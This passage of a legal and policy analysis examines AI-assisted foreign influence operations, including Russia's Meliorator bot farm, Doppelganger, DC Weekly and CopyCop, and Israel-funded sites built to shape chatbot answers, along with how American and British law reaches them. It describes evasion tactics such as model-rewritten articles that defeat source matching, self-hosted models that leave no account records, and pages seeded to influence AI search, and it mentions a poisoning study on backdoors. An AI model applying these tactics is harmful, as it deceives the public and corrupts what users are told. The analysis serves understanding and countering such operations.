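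Prosecutors dropped the case against Concord and its sister company in March 2020, a few weeks before the trial, so no jury ever considered the theory. They said Concord, a Russian company with no presence in the United States, would never face real punishment and was using the court's rules to obtain sensitive information about how the government investigates such operations. A late decision about classified material had also limited the evidence they could use. The charges against the agency and the 13 Russians remained, but a trial required defendants willing to come to court, and only Concord had come.

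The agency also provides a baseline for what such work required before generative AI. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the agency's team at 400 people, who at their peak published almost 1,000 items a week on 470 pages, accounts and groups, or about two and a half items per person. The material reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, though researchers still disagree about its effect.

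### Software that made up people

In July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had seized two domains and searched 968 accounts on X that were part of what it called an AI-enhanced "bot farm". A deputy editor-in-chief at RT had organised development of the bot farm's software in 2022, when the broadcaster's leaders wanted to reach people by means other than television. In early 2023 an FSB officer formed a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members included RT employees, and they and the officer had access to the bot farm.

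The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory issued with Dutch and Canadian agencies, explains how the software worked. An operator chose a type of person, and Meliorator filled in the location, political views and life story of each identity, or "soul". A separate set of "thoughts" listed the actions that one or more souls could perform, such as liking, reposting or commenting on other people's posts. The accounts posed as people of several nationalities and spread material to and about the United States, Ukraine, Israel and four European countries.

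Calling the system "AI-enhanced" may overstate its use of AI. The clearest use of AI described in the advisory is for profile photographs, and much of the rest is conventional automation. The most convincing accounts used data collected from the internet and no AI. Meliorator could answer direct messages but generally did not, because conversation would have required replies in real time. A current language model could easily handle those conversations, so the 2024 system is a poor guide to what an operator could do now.

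FBI agents found the people behind the accounts through ordinary records. According to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, another American agency gave the FBI a tip about RT, and X supplied the email addresses that operators had used to open the accounts. Many of those addresses belonged to two unfamiliar domains. The domains' buyer had used a fake identity, but a linked Google account led through a series of recovery addresses to an RT employee's phone number.

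The department relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, so it did not need to show that this employee was a foreign agent in the United States. Sanctions orders forbid Americans to supply goods or services to the people and organisations on the government's list. The department said that the FSB violated the act by using domains from an American provider, and that paying for them violated the money laundering laws. This theory did not depend on what the accounts posted or whether it was true.

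The operators used the domains to create the email addresses that X required for each new account. According to CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm*, an FBI official wrote that losing the domains would have "a significant impact" because the operators could no longer receive X's verification messages. X had already removed many of the accounts on its own, and it suspended those that were still active. The operation seems to have had little influence. The search warrant affidavit gave only two examples of posts, both videos of Vladimir Putin speaking, and one of the accounts had 23 followers.

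### The case for seizing Doppelganger's domains

Doppelganger, named for its copies of real news sites, was a larger operation with a similar legal weakness. On 4 September 2024, the Justice Department announced the Tenet Media indictment and unsealed an application to seize 32 of Doppelganger's domains. In the department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent describes two related efforts under Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior Kremlin official.

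Two Moscow companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, ran the copied news sites. Their fake Washington Post site carried the newspaper's logo and a real reporter's name and photograph, and its menus linked to the real one. Anyone who typed in a copied site's address generally found a blank or error page. Readers could reach an article only through its full link, usually posted on social media by an account posing as an American. ANO Dialog, a Russian non-profit, ran invented outlets such as 50 States of Lie and Election Watch.

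The agent had unusually good evidence of Kremlin direction. Ilya Gambashidze, the head of Social Design Agency, had kept notes on at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration, recording which proposals Kiriyenko liked. Other company papers included a plan for 200 Twitter accounts, four in each American state, posing as local activists. The papers also listed more than 2,800 influencers in 81 countries whom the company monitored, about a fifth of them in the United States. The planners wanted real people as well as fake accounts, and one set of meeting notes reads, "we need influencers! A lot of them and everywhere."

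Doppelganger's use of AI left records that helped investigators connect its parts. Records from Meta showed that it had apparently used AI tools to make images and videos for advertisements attacking American politicians. Records from OpenAI linked five email accounts to the purchase of services for writing and editing articles and comments. Browser cookies tied one of these accounts to 37 other email accounts, most with names matching the operation's invented outlets.

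The Justice Department based the seizure mainly on the money laundering law it also used in the Tenet case. In Tenet, the payments had allegedly promoted a FARA violation, so prosecutors still needed someone who should have registered. The law also covers payments that promote a sanctions violation, and prosecutors who use it that way do not have to show that anyone in the United States was an agent. Doppelganger's operators had sent money from abroad to lease domains from American companies, allegedly for the benefit of people under sanctions.

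The theory requires a sponsor who is already under sanctions, so it would have failed against a new contractor working for an official not yet under sanctions. The United States did not sanction Social Design Agency, Structura and their heads until March 2024, almost two years after the operation began leasing domains. The agent also did not list ANO Dialog among the parties under American sanctions. Kiriyenko was therefore essential to the case, because he had been on the list since March 2021.

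Some of the financial links were also indirect. The operators paid for certain domains with cards that American banks had issued to an American company with employees in Russia, and the agent inferred that the money had originally come from Russia. They bought other domains from a foreign seller, but part of the fee would have gone to the American company that manages the domain ending, such as .com. A judge could accept these inferences because a seizure warrant requires only probable cause.

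A secondary ground, trademark counterfeiting, applied to four domains that imitated the Washington Post, Fox News and the Jewish newspaper The Forward. The law requires a mark almost identical to a registered one, used in distributing goods or services for commercial advantage or financial gain. Free propaganda fits that last requirement poorly, though Social Design Agency was a commercial contractor. The ground was probably useful because the registries for several of these domains were in other countries, which made it harder to show a payment to an American company. It could not be used against 50 States of Lie, because nobody else owned the name.

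### What the seizure achieved

The government can seize a domain without catching anyone. It applies to a judge without telling the operators, and the company managing the domain then has to lock it and redirect visitors to a page announcing the seizure. Boyle, Pustilnik and Drell point out in *When DOJ Comes for Your Domain* (2025) that this lets the Justice Department act before it has proved a crime. The owners can contest the forfeiture in court, but an undercover contractor who did so would have to reveal their identity. Seizure also avoids a repeat of the Concord case, as long as no Russian defendant appears in court to demand the government's evidence.

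The agent argued that a restraining order or an injunction would not be enough, because other people might acquire the domains and use them for further crimes. But the operators could continue without those domains. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve replacements, most of them online within 24 hours. They kept the names of the seized sites but used different endings, such as .cc and .so. Several were registered within minutes or seconds of each other, and the old articles were moved across. A month after the seizures, the sites were publishing at about the same rate as before.

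Replacing the domains cost very little. In February 2023 one operator had paid $53.12 to lease three domains, including $38.64 for a website management subscription, so the names cost less than $5 each. The government had needed months of investigation and an affidavit of 277 pages, including attachments, but it might have been able to use the same evidence again. The new sites shared Google Analytics account numbers with the old ones, and all but one used Namecheap, an American company that had dealt with the operation before. A second warrant would have required much less work, if officials had been ready to apply within days.

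The seizure may have done more damage to the sites that copied newspapers. Readers reached them through links in social media posts, and those links stopped working when the domains were seized. DFRLab names only replacements for the operation's own brands, such as Recent Reliable News, whose new site held more than 31,000 articles by the end of September 2024, counting each translation separately. DFRLab found no sign that many people on social media were sharing or responding to any of this content.

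### DC Weekly before and after AI

Doppelganger used AI, but the court papers don't show how much difference it made. The best measurement of AI's effect comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and invented its journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. The Clemson team had already downloaded almost everything the site had published.

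Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles from partisan outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT, often changing only the name of the source. From that day, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators sometimes published the model's notes along with the article, including a note that the text "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". They also used the model to score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use.

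*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used this change as a natural experiment, comparing 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. The topic scores in the table compare June with October. They come from a separate language model, which rated its confidence that each statement applied to an article.

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output, relative to the busier period before AI | 1 | 2.4 |
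| Average topic entropy of an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Is international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Is US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The rise in output is smaller than warnings about AI propaganda might suggest, partly because the site had been copying articles, which takes almost no work. The 2.4 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much AI would save an operation that had been paying writers, as the Internet Research Agency did. The site had also slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues sensibly measured the increase against the busier months before that. They could not rule out that other changes, such as new staff or more money, contributed to the increase.

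Entropy measures how evenly an article is spread across topics. The researchers sorted the articles' vocabulary into 28 topics and estimated the share of each article, *p*, that belonged to each one. The entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*. With natural logarithms, an article on a single topic scores 0, and one split equally between two topics scores about 0.69. The average score rose by about half, and it also rose with every other number of topics they tried. This shows that individual articles mixed more subjects on average, but it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered a wider range.

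The change in sources is stronger evidence of a wider range. When the site could only copy, it needed articles that already had the right slant. With the model, it could add the cynicism to a mainstream report or translate something from Russian state media. The increased attention to guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel, though they could not tell whether the operators intended it.

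To test persuasion, they showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from a set of ten from each period. Participants read an article and rated their agreement with its main claim from 1 to 5. Both sets of articles raised agreement substantially above the level among people who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the website about equally credible in both periods. Most of the persuasion measure came from an earlier experiment by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*

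The evidence suggests that the site published much more without an obvious loss of quality. The experiment does not show that AI made the propaganda more persuasive, though with ten articles from each period it could have missed a modest difference. Human writers at established partisan outlets wrote the older articles, so matching them was a reasonable achievement for a 2023 model.

Before September 2023, anyone could find the source of a DC Weekly article by searching for a sentence from it. After that, such searches found nothing, which may be the most important change for investigators. Wack and colleagues, who mention this only in describing their method, could still match many articles to their sources because the site kept the same facts, quotations and pictures and published on the same day. A more careful operator could make this matching harder by changing the pictures and publishing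 a day later.

### Who saw it

DC Weekly's routine articles mostly served to make the site look genuine. Its operators used it to plant more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The story drew far more attention than the RT accounts or the Doppelganger replacements are known to have received, because real people shared it with real followers. None of them became a foreign agent by repeating a story they had found online, because nobody had asked them to repeat it.

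Publishing many articles could still have an effect even if few people read each one. People are more likely to believe a claim they have come across before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have long exploited this by posting the same message from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that a model could strengthen this tactic by wording the message differently each time. The repeated claims would then look less like a coordinated campaign to both readers and investigators.

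Daepp (2025) and eight co-authors interviewed people countering propaganda in Taiwan and India, as well as influencers, consultants and advertisers who make it in India. They found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor its main effect, and that talk of "deepfakes" had too much influence on the choice of countermeasures. This supports FARA's emphasis on who is paying rather than whether a text or picture is real. But many of the people making propaganda in India were working openly in domestic politics, so the finding may not apply to covert foreign work.

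AI is also making it easier for firms to start selling influence operations. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that lower costs let "a lot more firms" offer these services (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). The government will struggle to add new contractors to sanctions lists as fast as they appear. It also has fewer people looking for them, since the FBI, the State Department and the federal cybersecurity agency have all cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations.

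These measurements of reach come from operations that used models from 2023 and 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figures are a poor guide to how much an operator can publish in late 2026 or how well its accounts can hold a conversation. They are better evidence that publishing a lot does not by itself produce an audience.

### John Mark Dougan and Storm-1516

Researchers and journalists traced DC Weekly to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who moved to Moscow in 2016. After the site was exposed, more fake outlets using the same methods appeared under the names of American cities. The security company Recorded Future calls this network CopyCop. It supplies websites for a Russian operation that Microsoft calls Storm-1516, which is known for staged videos and invented scandals. Dougan has denied working for the Russian government.

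On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise and its director, Valery Korovin. The Treasury said the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had directed and funded the centre's use of generative AI to fill a network of at least 100 websites. In May 2025 the French agency VIGINUM counted 77 Storm-1516 operations since August 2023 and described links between Dougan, the centre and a GRU officer. By September 2025 Recorded Future had found more than 300 CopyCop sites created that year. The European Union sanctioned Dougan in December 2025.

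Both American foreign agent laws apply only to people who act within the United States, and Dougan, an American running websites from Moscow, could deny doing so. Sanctions law, however, applies to American citizens wherever they are. An American who knowingly worked for the GRU or the centre would probably be violating it, but prosecutors would still have to get him into a courtroom.

The network has also become harder to trace through AI companies. According to Treasury, the centre built its own server for its AI tools so that foreign hosting companies could not block it. Recorded Future reported that CopyCop was running modified versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets anyone download. An operator who does this has no account with an AI company, so investigators could not get the kind of records that helped them connect Doppelganger's websites.

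Treasury also alleged that the GRU had given money to people in the United States, whom it did not name, to help run the server and the websites. Foreign agent laws could apply to these people even if they wrote none of the content. Maintaining a server at a foreign government's direction could violate Section 951, and FARA's wording on indirect publishing, which counted against RM Broadcasting, might cover it too. Prosecutors would need to show what the helpers had agreed to do, and for whom. Someone who had only rented out space for a server could plausibly say they did not know the GRU was involved.

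## Clock Tower X: a registered campaign that promised content in volume

Some campaigns that mass-produce content do name their sponsor. On 18 September 2025 Clock Tower X, an American firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered under FARA to work for Israel. It filed its contract with the Justice Department, so identifying the sponsor took no technical or financial investigation. The formal client was the German branch of Havas, a French advertising group that works for Israel's foreign ministry through the Israeli government's advertising agency.

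### Quotas, radio shows and chatbots

Shaw (2025), in *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT*, reports that Havas would pay $6 million, or $1.5 million a month for four months, and that Clock Tower X would add matching funds of its own. Each month the firm had to produce at least 100 original videos, graphics, audio clips or texts, and 5,000 variants of them. It had to tailor 80 per cent of this content to Generation Z on platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube.

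The firm also promised at least 50 million paid impressions a month at an average of less than $2 per thousand. An impression is one appearance of an advert on a screen, whether or not anyone pays attention to it. At that price, 50 million impressions would cost under $100,000 a month, less than 7 per cent of Havas's fee, so the campaign could easily meet the target within its budget.

Clock Tower X also agreed to put its messages into the content of Salem Media Group, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is chief strategy officer. Salem's hosts already had the trust of an audience Israel wanted to win back.

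Responsible Statecraft quotes the contract's most novel promise, to supply "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". This meant pages that chatbots such as ChatGPT would draw on in their answers. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, helped design nine websites, and that the team built a mock AI platform to see which pages it would pick up. Well-sourced, tightly organised pages with a factual tone did best. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* counts at least 11 sites, including Fact Signal, Justorium and Truth About Iran. Each looks at first like an independent organisation.

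### What the filings revealed, and when

| Filing date | What the public could learn |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | $6 million fee, monthly quotas, plans for Salem and chatbots |
| 26 December 2025 | A further $9 million, including $3 million for advertising |
| 18 May 2026 | More than $15 million received, and $13 million of it passed to other companies |
| 7 June 2026 | $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026 |

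These sums add up to $46.5 million, the total in Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* treated the December filing as an increase from $6 million to $9 million, but the $15 million received by May fits only if the $9 million was added to the $6 million.

The contracts became less informative as the payments grew. The June filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists seven monthly payments, each marked "Digital Advertising". It describes the firm's work as "Activities consistent with the registration" and does not restate the quotas. The agreement is dated 2 June, although the payments start with April.

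The May filing, a supplemental statement, disclosed much more. Registrants must file one within 30 days of the end of each six-month period, though they can ask for an extension. Clock Tower X filed its statement eight months after registering. According to The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026), the statement listed payments of just under $5 million to a firm run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields, more than $500,000 to a Salem subsidiary for adverts, and $6 million to SparkFire, a company that uses AI to hold text conversations.

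Americans had been receiving the texts since November 2025. The senders gave names such as Emma, Sarah or John and said they belonged to "Friends for Peace". They asked for people's views on Israel, then sent links to videos and websites that Clock Tower X had made. Responsible Statecraft traced those links to the firm, but SparkFire's part in the campaign became public only in May. A campaign run in the six weeks before an election could be over long before its first supplemental statement was due.

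Calcalist's *Israel’s new influence campaign brings AI into the battle for American opinion*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that millions of people received the texts. A SparkFire spokesperson said human employees took part throughout. The company advertises a 45 per cent "conversion rate", implying that it persuades nearly half the people it talks to, but this sales claim does not show that the texts about Israel changed anyone's mind.

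The public also does not know whether the money affected what Salem broadcast. Salem and Parscale deny that anyone paid hosts to promote particular messages, and Salem's chief executive said the hosts express their own views and do not read outside scripts. Salem would not lose FARA's exclusion for American news outlets by selling adverts, but Parscale's two jobs at least raise the question of whether it qualifies, because the exclusion requires that no registered agent direct the outlet or determine its policies.

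It is hard to tell from the register whether Clock Tower X met its quotas. Four months at the agreed rate would have produced 400 originals and 20,000 variants. The Department of Justice index lists the firm's filings of material, numbered up to 170 by 2 August 2026 and including ten from 2 June, but a single filing can contain many items. One filing from July contains a calendar exported from a social media scheduling tool.

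The audience that outsiders could measure was small. Most of the websites had a few hundred visitors a month, and the most popular video on the campaign's "Allies for Peace" channel had about 8,900 views when Poulson checked. These figures exclude the paid adverts and the texts, which received much of the money.

The Justice Department could find out far more than the public can. According to the department, registrants must keep their correspondence with foreign principals, their financial records, and the names and addresses of people to whom they sent material. Department and FBI officials can inspect all of these records. But the department may accept a filing without checking it.

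Publicity did not deter Israel, although the House committee behind FARA had hoped it would deter propagandists. Monthly payments to Clock Tower X tripled after reporters published the first contract. Parscale used the register as a defence. He told the Washington Examiner, "You didn't 'uncover' anything", because his filings had already disclosed the work.

The timing of SKDK's withdrawal from a contract with Israel casts doubt on what might otherwise be a better example of deterrence. The Democratic public relations firm gave up the $600,000 contract, which included plans for automated posting that it denies carrying out. Shaw links the decision to a backlash, but SKDK ended its registration on 29 August 2025, more than two weeks before Shaw's outlet, Sludge, published its investigation.

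### The conspicuous statement and the duty to file

FARA imposes two duties on agents who distribute "informational materials", a term the Act does not define. They must send the Justice Department a copy within 48 hours of starting to distribute anything printed or likely to reach two or more people. They must also include a conspicuous statement with the names of the agent and the foreign principal and a notice that the department has more information.

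Clock Tower X's label names the firm as the distributor and Israel as the state it works for. On the firm's *Feeding You Fiction* (2025), a website attacking news coverage of Gaza, the label is at the bottom, below a form that asks for the visitor's email address and phone number. In the firm's printout of the site, the label is on the last of four pages. A visitor could easily watch the site's videos and leave without seeing it.

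The delay before filing also varied. The department received the July calendar a day after the post it shows. But it received Clock Tower X's *This is how we keep America safe* (2026), a campaign email printed on 23 April, only on 29 May. If the email had already gone out when it was printed, the firm missed the 48-hour filing deadline by weeks, though the printout may have been a test copy.

These duties still apply to reworded versions if the agent publishes them itself. All 5,000 variants need a label, but software can easily add the same sentence to each one. The extra work falls mainly on readers of the register, who must search through many near-identical posts for anything important.

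Even a fully automated publisher can comply with FARA. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website run by the American advertising firm Piro and paid for by Israel. The site published more than 100 articles in under a month. 404 Media ran three through a detection tool, which flagged everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. The articles have no bylines, but every page has a FARA label, and Piro files copies of them with the Justice Department.

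Personalised texts fit the rules less well. If a model writes a message for one recipient, the agent could argue that it need not be filed because the filing duty covers only material that will reach two or more people. The labelling duty has no such threshold, but the Act does not specify whether every reply in a long conversation needs its own label.

### Reposts and chatbot answers

The April email asked readers to share a link with their friends. Under the Irish Northern Aid ruling, this looks like a general appeal, so people who responded would not become Israel's agents or have to label what they shared. Anyone who followed the link would still find the label on the page, but someone who saw only a screenshot, a short clip or a paraphrase might not see it.

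Chatbots create a similar problem, because many answer questions by searching the web and summarising what they find. The label remains on the original page, but as The Intercept points out, users may have to ask for the sources, open the link and scroll to the bottom to see it. Drop Site News asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, one of Clock Tower X's sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini disclosed the Israeli connection, while Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot did not. AI companies can therefore pass the label on to users, but FARA does not require this unless they are acting for a foreign principal.

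The evidence that the websites change chatbots' answers is thin. When Drop Site asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, the chatbot answered "Yes" and listed Clock Tower X's site Allyvia as its top source. Disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis said the campaign was working. But Perplexity might have given the same answer without Allyvia, and one question is not enough to tell. Axios found no citations of the sites in ChatGPT's answers, and the Washington Examiner found none in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Neither reported testing Perplexity or Copilot, so their results do not conflict with Drop Site's. Parscale's team told Axios it was seeing success but would not release data.

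Text from the websites can also end up in the data used to train a model. The model might then repeat a claim without citing a page where the user could find a label. Drop Site mentions an Anthropic study in which about 250 malicious documents could create a "backdoor" in a model. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, so the study is little help in estimating how many articles it would take to change a model's account of a war.

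### The unfinished labelling rule

The Justice Department has been working on new FARA regulations since December 2021, when it asked for ideas. In January 2025 it proposed rules that included changes to labelling, and it received 16 substantive comments by the 3 March deadline, according to FARA.us. In August 2026, less than a week after Todd Blanche took office as Attorney General, the department gave notice that it planned to issue a final rule. It promised to "provide requested clarity on labeling digital media", according to Covington, but did not specify what the new labelling rule would require.

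A clear rule could stop agents from hiding the label at the bottom of a long page, or specify how to label a text conversation. But Congress would have to change the law to make an AI company or a stranger repeat the label, because the Act places the labeling duty only on agents.

### STOIC, the campaign that did not register

An earlier campaign attributed to Israel left no such record. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs was paying STOIC, an Israeli political marketing company, $2 million to influence Democratic members of Congress. According to Michigan Public (2024), one of the campaign's websites rated American universities as "safe" or "unsafe" for Jewish students, and another argued against a Palestinian state. The sites shared an IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet), which suggested they had the same owner.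 Technology companies that investigated found little sign that the campaign had attracted an audience.

No foreign agent case against STOIC is publicly known, and the Justice Department's list of FARA prosecutions up to October 2024 includes none. If STOIC had no agent in the United States, prosecutors would have faced the same difficulty they had with Doppelganger. They also could not have seized the domains on the theory used in that case, because STOIC's sponsor was not under American sanctions.

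Israel nevertheless put far more money into the registered campaign a year later. This may be because it wanted access to Salem's audience and help from experienced Republican consultants, and Americans who provided these would have had to register or risk prosecution.

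## How Britain, Australia, Canada, Singapore and Taiwan approach the same problem

STOIC and Doppelganger were hard to reach under American foreign agent laws because their operators worked abroad. Britain, Australia, Canada, Singapore and Taiwan have all passed new laws against foreign interference since 2018, and some of those laws avoid this difficulty. Britain's main foreign interference offence covers conduct anywhere in the world, and a Singaporean minister can have an account blocked without accusing anyone of being an agent. These laws have produced few convictions, and hardly any for publishing.

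### Britain's register

Britain opened its Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which has two tiers, on 1 July 2025. The political influence tier requires people to register if a foreign state instructs them to try to influence elections, government decisions or political parties in Britain. The enhanced tier covers a much wider range of activity, but only for named states and the bodies they control. The government's guidance, *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025), names only Russia and Iran, so a British version of Eileen Wang's website for Chinese officials would come under the political influence tier.

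The duty to register extends to anyone a foreign state instructs to "arrange for others to carry out" the work, according to *NTE 2025/19* (2025), a government notice to exporters. If a foreign ministry hires a London publicity firm, and the firm pays a local news site to run articles, the firm must register. The site's owner, who has dealt only with the firm, has no arrangement with a foreign state to declare, although FARA could treat both the owner and the firm as agents.

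Home Office guidance says a direction can be phrased as a request if the foreign state has some power over the person, for example because it is paying them. Funding alone is not a direction. This is close to the Justice Department's 2020 reading of "request" under FARA.

DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that in Britain people register the arrangement, not each activity under it. They have 28 days to register under the political tier and ten days under the enhanced tier, where they must also register before the activities begin. A firm that had promised 5,000 variants a month, as Clock Tower X did, could therefore cover them all with one registration. Publishing something does not count as a political influence activity if it is reasonably clear that a foreign power is behind it, so an honest label can replace registration, whereas American agents must both register and label.

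Failing to register is a crime if the person knew, or ought reasonably to have known, what kind of arrangement it was. The maximum sentence is two years under the political tier and five under the enhanced tier.

The public register had 11 entries on 5 March 2026, eight months after the scheme's launch, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* page. There may be more registrations, because the government publishes those in the enhanced tier only if they involve political influence. It promised an annual report, as soon as practicable after 30 June 2026, with the numbers of registrations, charges and convictions. When an MP asked how well the scheme regulated foreign actors, the minister, Jarvis (2026), in *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, replied that it "does not regulate the activity of foreign actors" and described it as a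 means of transparency and early disruption.

### The British interference offence

Covert operators are more likely to worry about the foreign interference offence in the *National Security Act 2023*, which carries up to 14 years in prison. *Foreign Interference* (2024), a lecture by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who monitors these laws, calls the offence a "three-legged stool". Prosecutors must prove prohibited conduct, a link to a foreign power, and either intent to cause an "interference effect" or recklessness about causing one.

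The link to a foreign power is the easiest of the three to prove. It exists if a foreign power instigated, directed or funded the conduct, or collaborated in it, and the connection can run through one or more companies. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knows about the link, or "ought reasonably to know" about it given what else they know. Under the *National Security Act 2023*, they can also rely on a defendant's intention to benefit a foreign power, without identifying which one. Section 951 has no equivalent to either rule.

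The "ought to have known" test depends on facts the person already had, so it does not oblige a publisher to investigate a client. It would still help prosecutors in a case like Tenet Media's. If a founder had seen the misspelled name, the missing online record and the payments from unrelated companies, a jury could consider those facts and convict without having to find that the founder deliberately avoided the truth.

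The prohibited conduct is harder to prove against a publisher. It can be another crime, coercion or a misrepresentation, and covert publishing will usually involve misrepresentation. A misrepresentation can concern someone's identity or purpose, and it can be true information presented misleadingly. But the person making it must know or intend that it is misleading. Tenet's founders would meet this test if they passed on a profile they knew to be false. A commentator who sincerely gave an opinion and believed the cover story would not, even if careless about the money. For unwitting intermediaries, the stricter rule on misrepresentation largely cancels out the looser one on knowledge of the foreign power.

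Prosecutors might get around this by relying on the offence of failing to register a Russian or Iranian arrangement. A person can commit that offence even if they only ought to have known about the arrangement, and on a literal reading the offence is itself prohibited conduct. A court might resist this reading, because it would turn a registration offence with a five-year maximum sentence into one with a 14-year maximum.

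The third element may exclude some propaganda. The Act's list of political processes covers elections, referendums, council and party proceedings, and groups of legislators. Its "political decisions" are those of ministers and local authorities. If no election were near, a campaign to turn farming towns against a trade measure would not obviously interfere with any of these. Prosecutors would probably have to argue that the campaign was meant to affect ministers' work or that it prejudiced "the safety or interests of the United Kingdom", which is a broad phrase.

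The offence suits invented personas much better. An operator in Moscow who has a language model pose as a British voter is misrepresenting an identity. The Act applies even if the operator never enters Britain, though Britain would still have to get the operator into court.

### British convictions under the 2023 Act

The first people convicted under the Act had recruited others to set fire to a London industrial estate for Russia in March 2024, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. A jury later found Howard Phillips guilty of assisting a foreign intelligence service after he offered to provide the defence secretary's personal details.

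A jury has considered the interference offence at least once. In May 2026 it convicted Chung Biu Yuen and Chi Leung Wai, a Border Force officer, of assisting a foreign intelligence service, in a case about spying for Hong Kong. But it could not agree on whether either man was guilty of foreign interference, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Two men jailed for Hong Kong spying offences* adds that Wai had misused Home Office computer systems. The case shows that a jury can be sure a defendant helped a foreign state and still not agree that he interfered in British affairs, though it is little guide to how the offence would apply to placed articles.

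The Act is also too recent to cover many known operations. In *R v Yuen and Wai*, the judge stressed that she was sentencing the men only for what they did after 20 December 2023, when the relevant provisions came into force (Cheema Grubb, 2026).

### Nathan Gill and the law of bribery

In the most informative British case about paid political messages, prosecutors used bribery law rather than the 2023 Act. Nathan Gill, who represented Wales in the European Parliament until January 2020, pleaded guilty to eight counts of bribery committed between December 2018 and July 2019. In November 2025 he was sentenced to ten and a half years in prison. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Former UKIP MEP jailed for taking bribes* puts the payments at around £40,000.

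According to the sentencing remarks in Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Nathan Gill* (2025), Oleg Voloshyn, a former pro-Russian Ukrainian MP, sent Gill scripts and talking points. The requests and the money came ultimately from Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician and close friend of Vladimir Putin. In December 2018 Gill read out one of Voloshyn's scripts word for word in the European Parliament, then sent him a video of the speech. In February 2019 Gill asked for talking points before an interview with 112 Ukraine, a television channel owned by an associate of Medvedchuk.

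Voloshyn then offered 5,000 euros if Gill could bring in other members of the European Parliament to speak. Gill persuaded three British members and a German one to give interviews that followed a script from Voloshyn. The next month, Gill arranged comments from five contributors, at least one of whom had taken part before. Prosecutors did not allege that the first group knew about the money, and the judge found no evidence that the second group did. These politicians were unwitting intermediaries and committed no crime.

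Gill's use of local intermediaries greatly increased his sentence. The judge gave him five and a half years for the first round of recruitment, on top of five years for all the other counts together. American law has no specific penalty for deceiving local intermediaries, but a judge can take the deception into account when sentencing.

The bribery charge also avoided the argument about sincerity that mattered so much in the cases of Omali Yeshitela and Linda Sun. The judge said it made no difference whether Gill believed what he was saying, because the crime was agreeing to take money for it. Prosecutors had to prove payments and promises, but not that a foreign state had directed him. Almost all of that evidence came from Gill's phone. Police seized it at Manchester Airport in September 2021 and he gave them the PIN, but they did not charge him until January 2025.

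This case would be no weaker if a language model had written every one of the scripts. But bribery law is of limited use against publishers, because it applies to people expected to act impartially, in good faith or from a position of trust. It might cover a staff editor who secretly took a sponsor's money, but probably not the owner of a small site or a commentator selling their own videos.

The 2023 Act might not have covered Gill's conduct even if it had been in force. It protects public functions carried out in Britain, or abroad on behalf of the Crown, and a member of the European Parliament speaking in Brussels or Strasbourg was doing neither. Prosecutors might have had to rely instead on the Act's protection of the "safety or interests" of the United Kingdom.

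### Designating the contractor

In July 2026 Britain gave the Home Secretary the power to designate organisations. According to Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026*, she must reasonably believe that the organisation has been involved in threats from a foreign power, including foreign interference, and consider designation necessary to protect the country. The government's factsheet, *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026), compares designation to banning a terrorist group. Once an organisation is designated, it is a crime to support or assist it, or to obtain material benefits from it.

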